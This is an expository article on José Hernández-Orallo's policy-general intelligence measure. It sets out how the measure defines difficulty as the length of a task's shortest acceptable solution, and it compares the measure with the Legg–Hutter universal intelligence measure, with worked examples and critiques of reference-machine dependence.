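# Policy-general intelligence: Hernández-Orallo's alternative to the Legg–Hutter measure

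## The Legg–Hutter measure, the C-test and the case against weighting environments

Policy-general intelligence is a proposed measure of how intelligent an agent is, whether a person, an animal or a machine. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, developed it in papers of 2014 and 2015 and in a book, *The Measure of All Minds* (2017). It scores an agent by its success at tasks of increasing difficulty, where a task's difficulty depends on how long a program must be to solve it. Hernández-Orallo proposed it as an alternative to universal intelligence, an older measure that averages an agent's success over every task a computer could pose and gives the most weight to tasks with short descriptions. Both measures use algorithmic information theory, the branch of computer science that measures information by the length of programs, and both aim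 to define intelligence without taking human abilities as the standard.

### Programs as descriptions

A program that prints a string also describes it. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long record of coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to its own length, because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

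Program lengths depend on the language, so defining K requires choosing a reference machine, a universal computer on which to measure every program. If the machine resembles the programming language Lisp, for example, objects made of lists have short programs. Changing the machine changes K by at most the length of a translator, since any universal computer can run a translator for any other.

The universal distribution uses these lengths to assign weights, giving an object of complexity K a weight of 2 to the power −K. An object whose shortest program is three bits long weighs 1/8, and one whose shortest program is ten bits long weighs 1/1,024. Each extra bit halves the weight, which expresses Occam's preference for simplicity numerically.

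### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They formalized this definition using reinforcement learning. An agent (π) interacts with a task (μ), which they call an environment. At each step, the task sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward for each correct guess. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, it has to notice the bias and change its guess.

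Legg and Hutter admit every computable task whose total reward cannot exceed 1. An agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · E[R(π, μ)]

where R(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π collects in task μ, E is the expected value, and the sum runs over all the tasks.

There are infinitely many tasks, so equal weights are impossible. Legg and Hutter chose the universal distribution because they regard the use of Occam's razor as part of intelligence. Someone who sees the series 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that prefers simple explanations will do well on average under weights that favour simple tasks.

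Legg and Hutter wanted to capture breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because chess is one task of modest weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, scores highest. It considers every computable task, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or compute K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but can't yet be used to test it.

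### The C-test

Hernández-Orallo had already built a working test from similar ideas. His C-test, published between 1998 and 2000, consists of letter series like those in IQ tests. Its novelty was that he calculated each series' difficulty, h, instead of deriving it from the success rates of earlier test-takers. He used Levin's Kt, a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that adds to a program's length the logarithm of the number of steps it runs for. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable.

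The series "a, d, g, j" has difficulty 9 and continues with m. The series "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has difficulty 12 and continues with g, because it interleaves a run backwards through the alphabet with a run forwards in steps of two. The series "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" has difficulty 14 and continues with d. Hernández-Orallo admitted only series whose shortest pattern had no alternative of similar complexity. This gave each question one defensible answer and made the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine.

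Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, writes the score as

I(π) = Σ_h h^e · (1/N) Σ_i Hit(π, x_{i,h})

For every difficulty h from 1 up to some maximum, the tester draws N series at random. Hit is 1 if the agent continues series x_{i,h} correctly and 0 otherwise, so the inner part is the hit rate at that difficulty. The outer sum adds the hit rates. All difficulties count equally when the exponent e is 0. When e is 1, a hit rate at difficulty 12 counts twice as much as the same rate at difficulty 6.

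When people took the test, their accuracy fell as h rose, and their scores correlated with their results on an ordinary IQ test. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) describes that correlation as high. The trials were preliminary, but they showed that a number computed from programs alone can predict which puzzles people find hard. The test worked less well for measuring machines. Fairly simple, specialised programs did reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accepted that the C-test could not be universal and perhaps covered only part of intelligence.

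### Where the task and its solution come apart

Legg and Hutter thought well of the C-test. Their main complaint was that it is static, because the subject watches a sequence and predicts but never acts on anything. They presented universal intelligence as the same idea extended to interactive tasks. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe broadly accepted this account in 2010, but by 2015 Hernández-Orallo no longer accepted it.

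His reason was that a letter series doesn't separate the complexity of a task from the complexity of its solution. The shortest program that generates "a, d, g, j" both describes the task and solves it, since anyone who has found it can continue the series. In an interactive task, the program that runs the task and the policy that does well in it are different programs, possibly of very different lengths. A task's complexity is roughly an upper limit on the complexity of a good policy for it, but a very complex task may have a trivially simple solution. Hernández-Orallo argues that C-test items were hard because of the complexity of their solutions, so anyone who extends the test to interactive tasks should keep that measure of difficulty. Legg and Hutter used the complexity of the task instead. They also replaced the outer sum, in which difficulties count equally or hard ones count for more,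 with a weight that shrinks as complexity grows.

Legg and Hutter considered weighting tasks by difficulty and decided against it. They describe a complex task, with intricate relations between actions and observations, in which the reward is always at its maximum whatever the agent does, so doing nothing solves it. They call it very natural to equate a problem's difficulty with the complexity of its simplest good solution, the definition Hernández-Orallo later adopted. But they argue that Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about how the world works, which an agent has to form before it knows which parts of the world affect its reward. They conclude that a measure meant to reward the correct use of the razor must weight tasks by their own complexity.

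The argument holds only if intelligence consists largely in applying Occam's razor, which not everyone accepts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the ground for the formula. The argument also has a gap. Even if a sensible agent should expect simple worlds when it is uncertain, this doesn't settle how much credit an examiner should give for success in them. Examiners commonly give more marks for harder questions.

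### Objections to the weights

Under the universal distribution, a few very simple tasks can dominate the score, even though they contain almost nothing to learn. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that about sixteen tasks, those with a complexity of four bits or less, have some 95 per cent of the weight and the infinitely many others share the rest.

The estimate is rough and depends on the code used to write the programs, as Hernández-Orallo (2014) shows in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*. Suppose programs are written in four-bit characters, one of which marks the end. Each additional character multiplies the number of possible programs by 15 and divides the weight of each by 16, so the total weight at each length is only a sixteenth lower than at the previous one. With twelve-bit characters it falls by one part in 4,096, which makes the total weight almost constant over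 short lengths. These figures rest on the generous assumption that every program describes a different task. The formula therefore doesn't have to concentrate the weight on sixteen tasks, but avoiding this by changing the code is awkward, because how far up the scale the measure reaches then depends on a detail of notation.

Others have tried to repair the weights. Bill Hibbard proposed leaving out all tasks below some minimum complexity, and Chris Wallace described weights that decline very slowly but still add up to 1. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that nobody knows where to put Hibbard's cut-off, and that a test without simple tasks cannot measure weak agents. Legg and Hutter stress simple tasks deliberately, because they think a machine that misses trivial regularities outside its speciality is not generally intelligent.

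Another complaint is that the measure includes tasks in which behaviour makes no difference. In a "heaven" every agent gets the full reward, and in a "hell" every agent gets nothing. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that such tasks carry a large weight on many reference machines, because "always output the same observation and reward" is a very short program. They would restrict the measure to tasks in which the agent can always affect its later rewards.

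The Legg–Hutter measure has a good defence here, because heavens and hells cannot change the order in which it ranks agents. A heaven adds the same amount to every agent's score and a hell adds nothing, so they only squeeze the scores together. This squeezing does matter in a practical test with a limited number of trials, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, found a simple remedy. Their test draws random programs in a minimal language with few instructions and discards those that lack instructions for reading input or writing output. It then runs each remaining program twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero and a heaven cancels against its reversed copy.

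The low weight of hard tasks is more difficult to defend. Suppose we use the simplest code, with one task at each complexity, so that the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent that solves everything up to 10 bits scores about 0.999, and one that solves everything up to 20 bits scores about 0.999999. Hernández-Orallo thinks the second agent should get double the score of the first. The weights put these two agents in the right order, but they can put others in the wrong order. An agent that solves only the two simplest tasks scores 0.75, while an agent that solves every task except the simplest scores 0.5.

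The Legg–Hutter measure gives every hard task a low weight because, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note, a hard task always has a long description. Legg and Hutter can answer that their weights track complexity, not difficulty, and that many complex tasks are easy. That is true, but hard tasks still get low weights, along with many easy ones.

A better defence treats the weights as a guess about which problems an agent will meet. Hernández-Orallo partly supports this defence. In *AI Evaluation* (2016), he discusses the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no method beats any other on average if all possible problems are equally likely. He replies that real problems come from physical laws, natural processes and living creatures, so patternless ones should be less common, and he finds a universal distribution much more plausible than a uniform one. This justifies the weights if the aim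 is to forecast how well an agent will do in the world. It is a weaker reason to use them in a measure of ability, because easy problems are far more frequent than hard ones in most people's lives, and a test made up in those proportions would barely separate a good mathematician from an average one.

### The choice of reference machine

The most serious objection is that the ranking depends on the machine. A ten-bit translator between machines changes K by at most ten bits, which hardly matters for an object with a complexity of a million bits. But in the universal distribution, the same ten bits can multiply a task's weight by 1,024, and much of the weight is on the tasks with the shortest programs, for which a few bits matter most. Hernández-Orallo concludes that the formula is a "metadefinition" that can yield virtually any measure of performance, depending on the machine chosen.

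*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Leike and the measure's co-inventor Hutter, proves how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. The proof starts with the first action of AIXI built on some reference machine. It defines a task in which that action leads to a hell, with zero reward for ever, and any other first action leads to a heaven. A second reference machine then gives this task 99.9 per cent of the weight and divides the remainder among all tasks in their old proportions. The new weighting is still universal, since every computable task keeps some weight. Under it, this AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

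Conversely, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. The construction uses a task that runs normally while the agent follows the chosen policy and turns into a hell at the first deviation. Leike and Hutter call the resulting measure of intelligence entirely subjective.

Legg and Hutter foresaw the problem but underestimated it. In 2007 they acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They suggested using only simple machines, and expected the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness added that very powerful agents will do well on any machine if they can train on sample tasks before the test. Such training would presumably help an agent avoid the trap that Leike and Hutter set for AIXI, since an agent that had met the dominant task a few times would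 learn not to start with the fatal action. For ordinary learning programs, Legg and Veness expected the machine to matter, but perhaps not enough to rule out a useful test. They also considered a complex machine modelled on the real world, which would give common problems the most weight, but set it aside for the time being because it was too hard to build.

The remaining hope is that some principle will exclude the rigged machines as unnatural. One might require that an acceptable machine and a standard one can each imitate the other using a short translator. Leike and Hutter calculated that, in their own constructions, a machine rigged in favour of a given policy needs a translator of about ten bits to run the standard machine, if the rigging is to be good to one part in a thousand. No reasonable limit would exclude a translator that short. The translator in the other direction has to contain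 the favoured policy, so a limit there would exclude machines rigged for complicated policies but not those rigged for simple ones, such as doing nothing. The requirement also presupposes a standard machine, and the choice of that machine is itself arbitrary. Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard by weighting all machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but the stable set of weights he was looking for does not exist. Hernández-Orallo's alternative also depends on a choice of machine if difficulty is defined as the length of a solution, because that is a program length too.

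## Difficulty as the length of the shortest good-enough solution

Before anyone can measure the length of a solution, they have to decide what counts as one. Hernández-Orallo assumes that every task μ returns a result R between 0 and 1. He chooses a tolerance ε and calls a policy π acceptable if its expected result is at least 1 − ε. The difficulty of the task is then the length of its shortest acceptable policy:

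h(μ) = min{L(π) : E[R(π, μ)] ≥ 1 − ε}

Here L(π) is the length in bits of the policy's program on the chosen reference machine. Suppose ε is 0.1. If the shortest program that averages 0.9 or more is 12 bits long, the task has difficulty 12. If no program averages that much, the difficulty is infinite.

### Good enough on average

A test from animal psychology shows the effect of the tolerance. The animal sees two panels of dots and must choose the one with fewer. The dots vary in size, so the panel with fewer dots isn't always the lighter one. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) describes a program that takes this test without counting. It picks random points on each panel, checks how many land on a dot and chooses the panel that seems lighter. It is right 86.75 per cent of the time with 100 points per panel, 84.95 per cent with 50 and 74.6 per cent with 10. Many animal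 studies treat 80 per cent as success, which corresponds to an ε of 0.2, so 50 points are enough but 10 are not.

Each answer in this test scores either 1 or 0. If the tolerance applied to every result, one wrong answer would disqualify a policy, and the sampling program would never be acceptable. Applying it to the expected result allows for randomness in both the task and the policy, but it also means that an acceptable policy may fail completely in rare cases, provided it does well in the rest.

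The average also has to be taken over a range of questions. If a task consisted only of the division 1252/626, its shortest acceptable policy would be "answer 2", and the task would be exactly as difficult as one consisting only of 6/3. A policy doesn't need to be able to divide unless the task draws its questions from a large set. Therefore, h describes a whole task rather than a single question in it.

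Hernández-Orallo had earlier considered a stricter definition, based on the simplest policy that gets the best possible result. He rejects it in *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) as too narrow, because a much simpler policy may do almost as well. In his example, the best policy has a complexity of 30, but one with a complexity of 14 gets a result close to the best. In the dot test, a perfect score requires counting, so the stricter definition would exclude the sampling program. The best possible result can also be hard to calculate, and a trivial slip would disqualify an excellent agent.

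The tolerance ε is arbitrary. Hernández-Orallo thinks this matters little, since every task has a counterpart with the same rules and rescaled results, and he suggests that one could fix the threshold at 0.5. That is reasonable for an average over all possible tasks, but for a particular task the tolerance can determine whether sampling is enough or counting is necessary, so the task's difficulty means little unless one also knows ε.

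### Complex tasks with simple solutions

A video game could have a backdrop of a million random black and white pixels and still be won by always pressing "left". Any program that runs the game has to contain the backdrop, so the game's complexity is about a million bits and its weight in the Legg–Hutter measure is about 2 to the power −1,000,000. The policy "always press left" takes only a few bits to describe, so the game's difficulty is close to zero.

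The complexity of the correct actions is also a poor measure of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo describes a task that shows the agent a patternless stream of symbols and rewards it for repeating each one. The correct sequence of actions is as patternless as the stream, and therefore very complex, although the policy "copy what you see" is short.

The opposite case, a simple task whose best policy is long, can't occur if there is no limit on how long policies may run. Hernández-Orallo proves this for deterministic tasks by turning the task's description into a policy. The policy simulates every possible sequence of actions in the task and then carries out the best one. Its program consists of the task's description, the number of steps to simulate and a fixed amount of code for the search, so it is only slightly longer than the description.

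### No agent succeeds beyond its own length

Under this definition, no agent is acceptable on a task whose difficulty exceeds the agent's own length. The difficulty h(μ) is the length of the shortest acceptable policy for the task μ, so if an agent π is acceptable on μ, then h(μ) ≤ L(π).

The agent characteristic curve shows the agent's average success at each difficulty, meaning the share of tasks on which it is acceptable. For an agent of 80 bits, the curve is zero from difficulty 81 onwards. Below that it is never higher than 1, so the area under it is at most 80. Every difficulty can therefore count equally, and the total stays finite without the shrinking weights that Legg and Hutter needed.

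The proof depends on judging each result as either acceptable or not. If agents were scored on their raw results instead, a program that tossed a coin would average 0.5 on tasks with two possible answers, however hard the tasks were. The area under its curve could then be infinite.

Since h depends on a single program, one freakishly short solution can change it a great deal. Hernández-Orallo offers a variant that takes all acceptable policies into account:

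h(μ) = −½ log₂ Σ 2^(−2L(π))

The sum runs over the acceptable policies. If there is only one, of length k, the difficulty is k, as before. If every program of k bits or more is acceptable, the difficulty falls to about half of k. Additional solutions can only lower the difficulty, so the boundedness result still holds. He nevertheless uses the simpler definition for the rest of his analysis.

### Chess

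Legg and Hutter remark that chess can be played largely by brute-force search. The rules are short, and a short program can follow every possible continuation to the end of the game and choose the best move. With unlimited time, it plays perfectly. If difficulty depends only on program length, chess is therefore easy, because the program is hardly longer than the rules. Similarly, Hernández-Orallo notes that the shortest sudoku solver is an exhaustive search, and that the shortest program for addition counts upwards one at a time.

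The obvious repair is to count computing steps as well, as the C-test did by using Levin's Kt. The difficulty of a task becomes the smallest value, among its acceptable policies, of

L(π) + log₂ S(π, μ)

where S is the expected number of steps that the policy takes. If brute-force chess takes 10^40 steps, they add about 133 bits to the length of the program. That is a large addition, considering that Hernández-Orallo thinks a test for feasible agents would never need difficulties above 200.

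This is only a partial fix, because the logarithm gives running time little weight. A program that plays well in 10^10 steps saves only about 100 bits compared with the brute-force search. If its knowledge of chess takes up more than that, brute force still has the lowest sum of length and log time, and the difficulty of chess then doesn't indicate how long a practical chess program has to be.

The boundedness result also fails once steps are counted. Suppose a 50-bit program solves larger and larger versions of a puzzle by exhaustive search, each version takes twice as many steps as the one before, and no better method exists. Each version is then one bit harder than the last, yet the same program solves them all. Its curve need never reach zero, so the examiner must again give less weight to high difficulties or stop at some maximum.

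A limit on the number of steps restores the bound. If the test stops every agent after 10^12 steps, the 50-bit program can't solve anything harder than about 90 bits. Another option is to keep length as the measure of difficulty but accept only solutions that are fast enough. Brute-force chess would then be too slow, and the difficulty of chess would be the length of the shortest program that plays well within the time allowed. Hernández-Orallo is wary of making an agent's result depend on its internal steps, because a behavioural test should depend only on what the agent does. But he says the bound also holds when the task itself is timed and the agent's speed is finite, as in a chess match with a clock.

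### Short programs that learn

Even with a time limit, the definition also caps a task's difficulty at the length of any learning program that can master it. Suppose a learning program of 5,000 bits can master a thousand tasks within the time allowed. It is an acceptable policy for each of them, so none has a difficulty above 5,000, however long a program written specially for it would be. The learner's own curve also ends at 5,000. A much longer program full of special-purpose routines may reach higher difficulties, and the measure gives the learner no extra credit for mastering so many tasks with so little code.

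This is the boundedness result applied to a short, versatile agent. The score stays finite because no agent can score above its own length, so compact agents have the lowest limit. One defence of this limit is that a task isn't really hard if a short program can learn it. But people usually regard learning many things from little built-in knowledge as a sign of intelligence, and under this definition it counts as evidence that those things were easy.

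A task's difficulty depends heavily on how many attempts the agent gets. Hernández-Orallo considers the task of reproducing a long fixed text, which the agent sees after each attempt. If the agent gets only one attempt, or loses its memory between attempts, its program must contain the text in compressed form. If it keeps its memory over many attempts, a program that copies the text from the previous attempt is enough. With unlimited attempts, one short program can try every possible policy and then stick to the best, so its length is an upper limit on the difficulty of every solvable task.

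In *General Intelligence*, a chapter of his book, Hernández-Orallo (2017) asks whether a single policy could be acceptable for all solvable tasks. By the boundedness result, this is possible only if the difficulty of solvable tasks has an upper limit. When agents get a single attempt, there is no such limit, because a task can demand one particular patternless string of n bits, with no hints. Solving it takes a program of about n bits, and n can be as large as we like.

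Counting steps doesn't by itself exclude the program that tries everything, because S is the average number of steps per attempt. If the search takes 2^50 steps, it adds about 40 bits to the difficulty when the agent then gets about a thousand attempts, but almost nothing when the agent gets 2^50 attempts.

### Difficulty as the effort of finding a solution

Hernández-Orallo's fuller account, in *Stochastic Tasks* (2015), defines difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to acquire an acceptable policy, including the steps spent trying out and verifying candidates. He keeps this view in *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty* (2017), a chapter of his book.

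The calculation relies on Levin search, a method that tries all programs in a fixed order. In phase i, it runs every program of up to i bits, giving a program of length L up to 2^(i−L) steps, so shorter programs can run for longer. For example, a 10-bit solution that needs 32 steps to run and check finishes in phase 15, since 2^(15−10) is 32. By the end of that phase, the whole search has taken fewer than 2^16 steps. In general, the search takes fewer than 2^(k+1) steps, where k is the length of the solution plus the logarithm of the steps needed to run and check it. This is why Kt adds a length to a logarithm. One more bit of program doubles the number of candidates, which lengthens the search as much as doubling the running time does.

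In tasks that involve chance, one trial can't show that a policy is acceptable. Hernández-Orallo therefore adds a third term for the number of trials, B, needed to verify it:

L(π) + log₂ S(π, μ) + log₂ B(π, μ)

B grows with the variance of the policy's results and shrinks with the square of the margin by which its average result exceeds the threshold. In the dot test, with a threshold of 80 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the program that samples 50 points needs about 200 trials and the one that samples 100 points needs about 97. The second program takes roughly twice as many steps per trial, which adds one bit, but its shorter verification removes about one bit, so finding either solution takes almost the same effort.

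This account partly solves the problem with short learners. The search includes some learning programs, so our 5,000-bit learner is still an acceptable policy for its thousand tasks. But its computing steps and the trials needed to verify it now count toward difficulty. Tasks that it masters slowly can therefore be harder than those it masters quickly, and their difficulties can exceed 5,000. The required level of confidence also determines the number of trials, so the examiner no longer has to choose that number separately.

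The correction is small, however, because a task on which the learner needs a million times as many steps can be at most about 20 bits harder as a result. If the test limits steps and trials, the learner's curve still ends at the learner's own length plus the logarithms of those limits. Without such limits, the total may be infinite unless further weighting is applied.

Whether the remaining cap matters depends on how fast short programs can learn. Levin search is a short program that can solve a vast range of problems. Chedid (2017) explains in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* that its running time is at most the time needed to run and check the fastest solution, multiplied by 2 to the power of that solution's length. For a 60-bit solution, the factor is about 10^18. Under any realistic time limit, blind search therefore lowers the difficulty of very few tasks,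 whereas a learner that uses hints and feedback well could lower the difficulty of many.

For any fixed proof system, a single search algorithm is optimal in time for all formulas, so the algorithm's length can't separate the easy formulas from the hard ones. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) assigns each formula a number that characterises the time any search algorithm needs to prove it. In some proof systems this number is large even for formulas with short proofs, which supports Hernández-Orallo's decision to measure the effort of finding a solution as well as its length.

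### The cost of calculating difficulty

Nobody can calculate h in general if it depends on length alone. Ruling out a shorter solution would require knowing what every shorter program eventually does, and some may run forever. Counting steps as well as length solves this problem in principle. Once a tester has found a solution whose length plus the base-2 logarithm of its number of steps is 60 bits, a program of length L can beat it only by succeeding in fewer than 2^(60−L) steps, so the tester can stop it there.

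In practice the search is still enormous. Legg and Veness objected that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test had required running over 2 trillion programs. Many of the programs in their own test had 20 symbols or more, and they considered such a search intractable for these. They drew programs at random instead, which requires no such search because short programs come up more often anyway. They accepted that, as a result, they never know how complex a given task is.

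Hernández-Orallo replied that the work falls to the people who build the test, not those who use it. They do it once, and the result is a small set of informative tasks of known difficulty, whereas an agent facing randomly drawn tasks may spend its time on thousands of useless ones. Psychometricians likewise put most of their effort into choosing good questions and discard any whose difficulty is doubtful. He also pointed out that Legg and Veness were discussing the complexity of tasks, while his definition concerns the complexity of policies.

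The argument that the search need only be done once is convincing for easy tasks. Two trillion runs are worth doing if many examiners will use the result. But each additional bit of difficulty doubles the number of candidates, so a solution 20 bits longer would take about a million times as many runs, and no one could complete a blind search at 200 bits even once. Distinguishing tasks from policies doesn't reduce the computation either, because one still has to run each candidate policy in the task, and run it many times if chance is involved.

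For hard tasks, examiners will usually know only an upper limit on difficulty, namely the length of the shortest solution anyone has found. If they have missed a shorter one, an agent that finds it will get credit for solving a harder task than it did.

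## How policy-general intelligence weights difficulties, solutions and tasks

To get a score from tasks sorted by difficulty, an examiner has to decide how much each difficulty counts and how to divide its weight among the tasks of that difficulty. Hernández-Orallo compares three ways of doing this, which he labels A, B and C. Each amounts to a procedure for drawing a task at random.

Under scheme A, which is the Legg–Hutter measure, the examiner draws a task directly, with probability proportional to 2^(−K). Under scheme B, the examiner first draws a difficulty, with all difficulties equally likely, and then draws a task of that difficulty with probability proportional to 2^(−K). Under scheme C, the examiner draws a difficulty in the same way, then draws a solution whose length equals that difficulty, with all such solutions equally likely, and finally draws a task for that solution with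 probability proportional to 2^(−K).

Scheme C is policy-general intelligence. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, defines it by a uniform distribution over the solutions at each difficulty, aggregated over a range of difficulties. As a formula, the score of an agent π is

Ψ(π) = Σ_h (1/N(h)) Σ_s Σ_μ (2^(−K(μ)) / ν(s)) · A(π, μ)

Here A is 1 if the agent is acceptable on task μ and 0 otherwise. The inner sum runs over the tasks for which s is a shortest acceptable policy, and ν(s) is the total of 2^(−K) over those tasks, so their weights add up to 1. The middle sum runs over the N(h) solutions of length h. The outer sum adds up the success rates at each difficulty, because there is no uniform distribution over infinitely many difficulties. It stays finite because no agent succeeds at difficulties greater than its own length.

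The last step keeps the factor 2^(−K) because infinitely many tasks can have the same solution, so they cannot all have equal weight. Hernández-Orallo also thinks it is desirable to favour the simplest tasks of a given difficulty, just as a game designer tries to make a hard game from few rules. He considered favouring tasks that are easy to describe once the solution is known, but decided that this would distort the notion of difficulty.

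### A worked example

An example with five tasks shows that the choice of scheme matters. Any policy solves T1, and each of the other tasks has its own shortest solution. Agent X solves T1 and T2, while agent Y solves every task except T2.

| Task | K | Difficulty | Solved by | Weight under A | Weight under B | Weight under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1 | 1 | X and Y | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| T2 | 3 | 2 | X | 0.125 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
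| T3 | 4 | 2 | Y | 0.0625 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| T4 | 5 | 3 | Y | 0.031 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| T5 | 7 | 3 | Y | 0.008 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Score of X | | | | 0.625 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Score of Y | | | | 0.602 | 2.33 | 2.5 |

Under scheme A, X ranks first because T2 weighs more than T3, T4 and T5 together. Under B and C, Y ranks first because it solves both of the hardest tasks and X solves neither. T1, in which behaviour makes no difference, has 69 per cent of the total weight under A but a third under B and C.

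### Diverse solutions

Schemes B and C differ in how they treat tasks that share a solution. Suppose we add a sixth task with a complexity of 3 and the same shortest solution as T2. That solution's share of the weight at difficulty 2 rises from 67 to 80 per cent under B but stays at 50 per cent under C.

The main argument for policy-general intelligence is that it ensures varied solutions. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, points out that an examiner who draws tasks by their own descriptions has no control over this variety. Scheme B guarantees a range of difficulties, but the solutions at each difficulty might all be of the same kind. Drawing solutions evenly prevents this, and it is possible because there are only finitely many programs of each length.

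In 2014 Hernández-Orallo had been less enthusiastic about scheme C, calling scheme B the "more natural and simpler" extension of the C-test. He thought C's extra step worthwhile only if it made tests easier to build, with the examiner generating tasks and agents and recording which agents solve which tasks.

Scheme C guarantees that no single program dominates a difficulty, but different programs can be very similar. For example, some 20-bit solutions consist of a 5-bit routine and a 15-bit number, such as "press left n times, then press right". If every 15-bit number gives a different solution, this routine accounts for about 1/32 of all the solutions at difficulty 20. A 10-bit routine with a 10-bit number accounts for only about 1/1,024, so variations on simple ideas are the most common.

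The same arithmetic applies across difficulties. There are about 2^h programs of length h, and they share a total weight of 1, so each weighs about 2^(−h). These are the weights of the universal distribution, so policy-general intelligence keeps Occam's preference for simplicity but applies it to solutions instead of tasks.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, gives a reason for this move. He writes that the programs in the Legg–Hutter formula are questions, and that longer programs are harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight. Giving short programs more weight would make sense, he writes, if they were answers, since simpler answers are better.

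### A missing condition in the 2014 formula

The formula above includes a task under a solution only if no shorter policy is acceptable on that task. The formula Hernández-Orallo published in 2014 lacks this condition. The first line of his derivation limits the tasks to those of difficulty h, but the next line includes every task the solution can solve, regardless of the task's difficulty.

Taken literally, this makes the easiest tasks count again at every difficulty. The solution to T4 also solves T1, because any policy does. T1 has a weight of 0.5 and T4 a weight of 0.031, so T1 gets 94 per cent of the weight for T4's solution. If each solution solves only its own task and T1, X scores 2.91 and Y scores 2.90, and the order is again that of the Legg–Hutter measure. An agent that solves only T1 scores 2.81 out of 3.

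With infinitely many difficulties, T1 would have at least half the weight at each one, so every agent would earn at least half a point at each and its total score would be infinite. The proof that scores are finite assumes that tasks solvable by short programs appear only at low difficulties.

Hernández-Orallo almost certainly intended the condition. In 2015, he left out the formula but repeated in words that every task on which a policy is acceptable counts. In 2018, however, he wrote that an agent's expected success under scheme C corresponds to the area under its characteristic curve. That curve shows success on tasks of each difficulty, so the statement is true only if the tasks drawn for a solution of length h have difficulty h.

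Restoring the condition also changes which solutions count. A 20-bit program that behaves exactly like a 12-bit one is never a shortest solution, so it has no tasks and the examiner must leave it out of N(h). The number of solutions is then lower than the number of programs, and no general procedure can calculate that number of solutions. A task with several shortest solutions gets some weight from each of them.

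Scheme C also requires each solution to have a single difficulty. If difficulty includes computing steps, the same program can be quick on one task and slow on another, so it can have more than one difficulty. Hernández-Orallo noticed a version of this problem in 2014, when he considered making speed a condition of acceptability. He concluded that scheme C would not work in that case, because the probability of a solution at a given difficulty would depend on the task. He later came to prefer defining difficulty as search effort, but that definition needs a further rule for assigning solutions to difficulties before it fits the formula.

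### Dependence on the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo also argues for schemes B and C on the grounds that they depend less on the choice of reference machine. Switching between machines with a ten-bit translator can multiply a task's weight in the Legg–Hutter measure by 1,024, but it moves the task at most ten bits along the difficulty scale.

A machine that Hibbard designed shows the difference. Its one-bit program "1" runs a task of his choice, and every other program must start with n + 1 zeros. If n is 10, the chosen task has a weight of one half in the Legg–Hutter measure and all the others together have less than a thousandth, so the chosen task almost entirely determines an agent's score.

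Suppose we rig a machine for solutions in the same way, so that the policy "do nothing" takes one bit and every other program becomes 11 bits longer. Under scheme C, the tasks solved by doing nothing get a difficulty of their own, worth one point. All other solutions move up the scale together. An agent that solved everything up to 100 bits on the old machine now scores about 101.

If an agent solves every task up to difficulty 100 and none harder, then on any machine connected to the original by ten-bit translators, it solves every task up to at least difficulty 90 and none above 110. A five-bit policy that does nothing is at most 15 bits long on the new machine, so it scores at most 15. As long as there are tasks at every difficulty, changing machines can't put the do-nothing policy ahead of the first agent. The Legg–Hutter measure has no such guarantee, since Leike and Hutter showed that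 a short translator is enough to rig a machine in favour of doing nothing.

Agents that solve only some of the tasks at each difficulty don't have this protection. Each solution weighs about 2^(−h), so lengthening it by ten bits divides its weight by 1,024, just as in the universal distribution. Suppose an agent solves only the tasks of up to 100 bits whose shortest solution ends in a 0. If half the solutions at each difficulty end in a 0, it scores 50. Now suppose the machine is changed so that programs ending in a 0 need a prefix of ten zeros, while those ending in a 1 run as before. At each difficulty, the solutions the agent can't find now outnumber those it can by about a thousand to one, and its score falls to about 0.1. This machine is as contrived as Hibbard's, but its translators are just as short.

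The weights inside each difficulty also depend on the machine, as Hernández-Orallo concedes. Suppose a new machine raises the complexity of T2 from 3 to 13 and changes nothing else. Under scheme A, X's score falls from 0.625 to 0.500, below Y's. Under B, it falls from 1.67 to 1.00. Under C, it remains 1.5, because T2 is the only task for its solution. Scheme C therefore confines the effect to tasks that share a solution, an advantage over B that doesn't depend on diversity.

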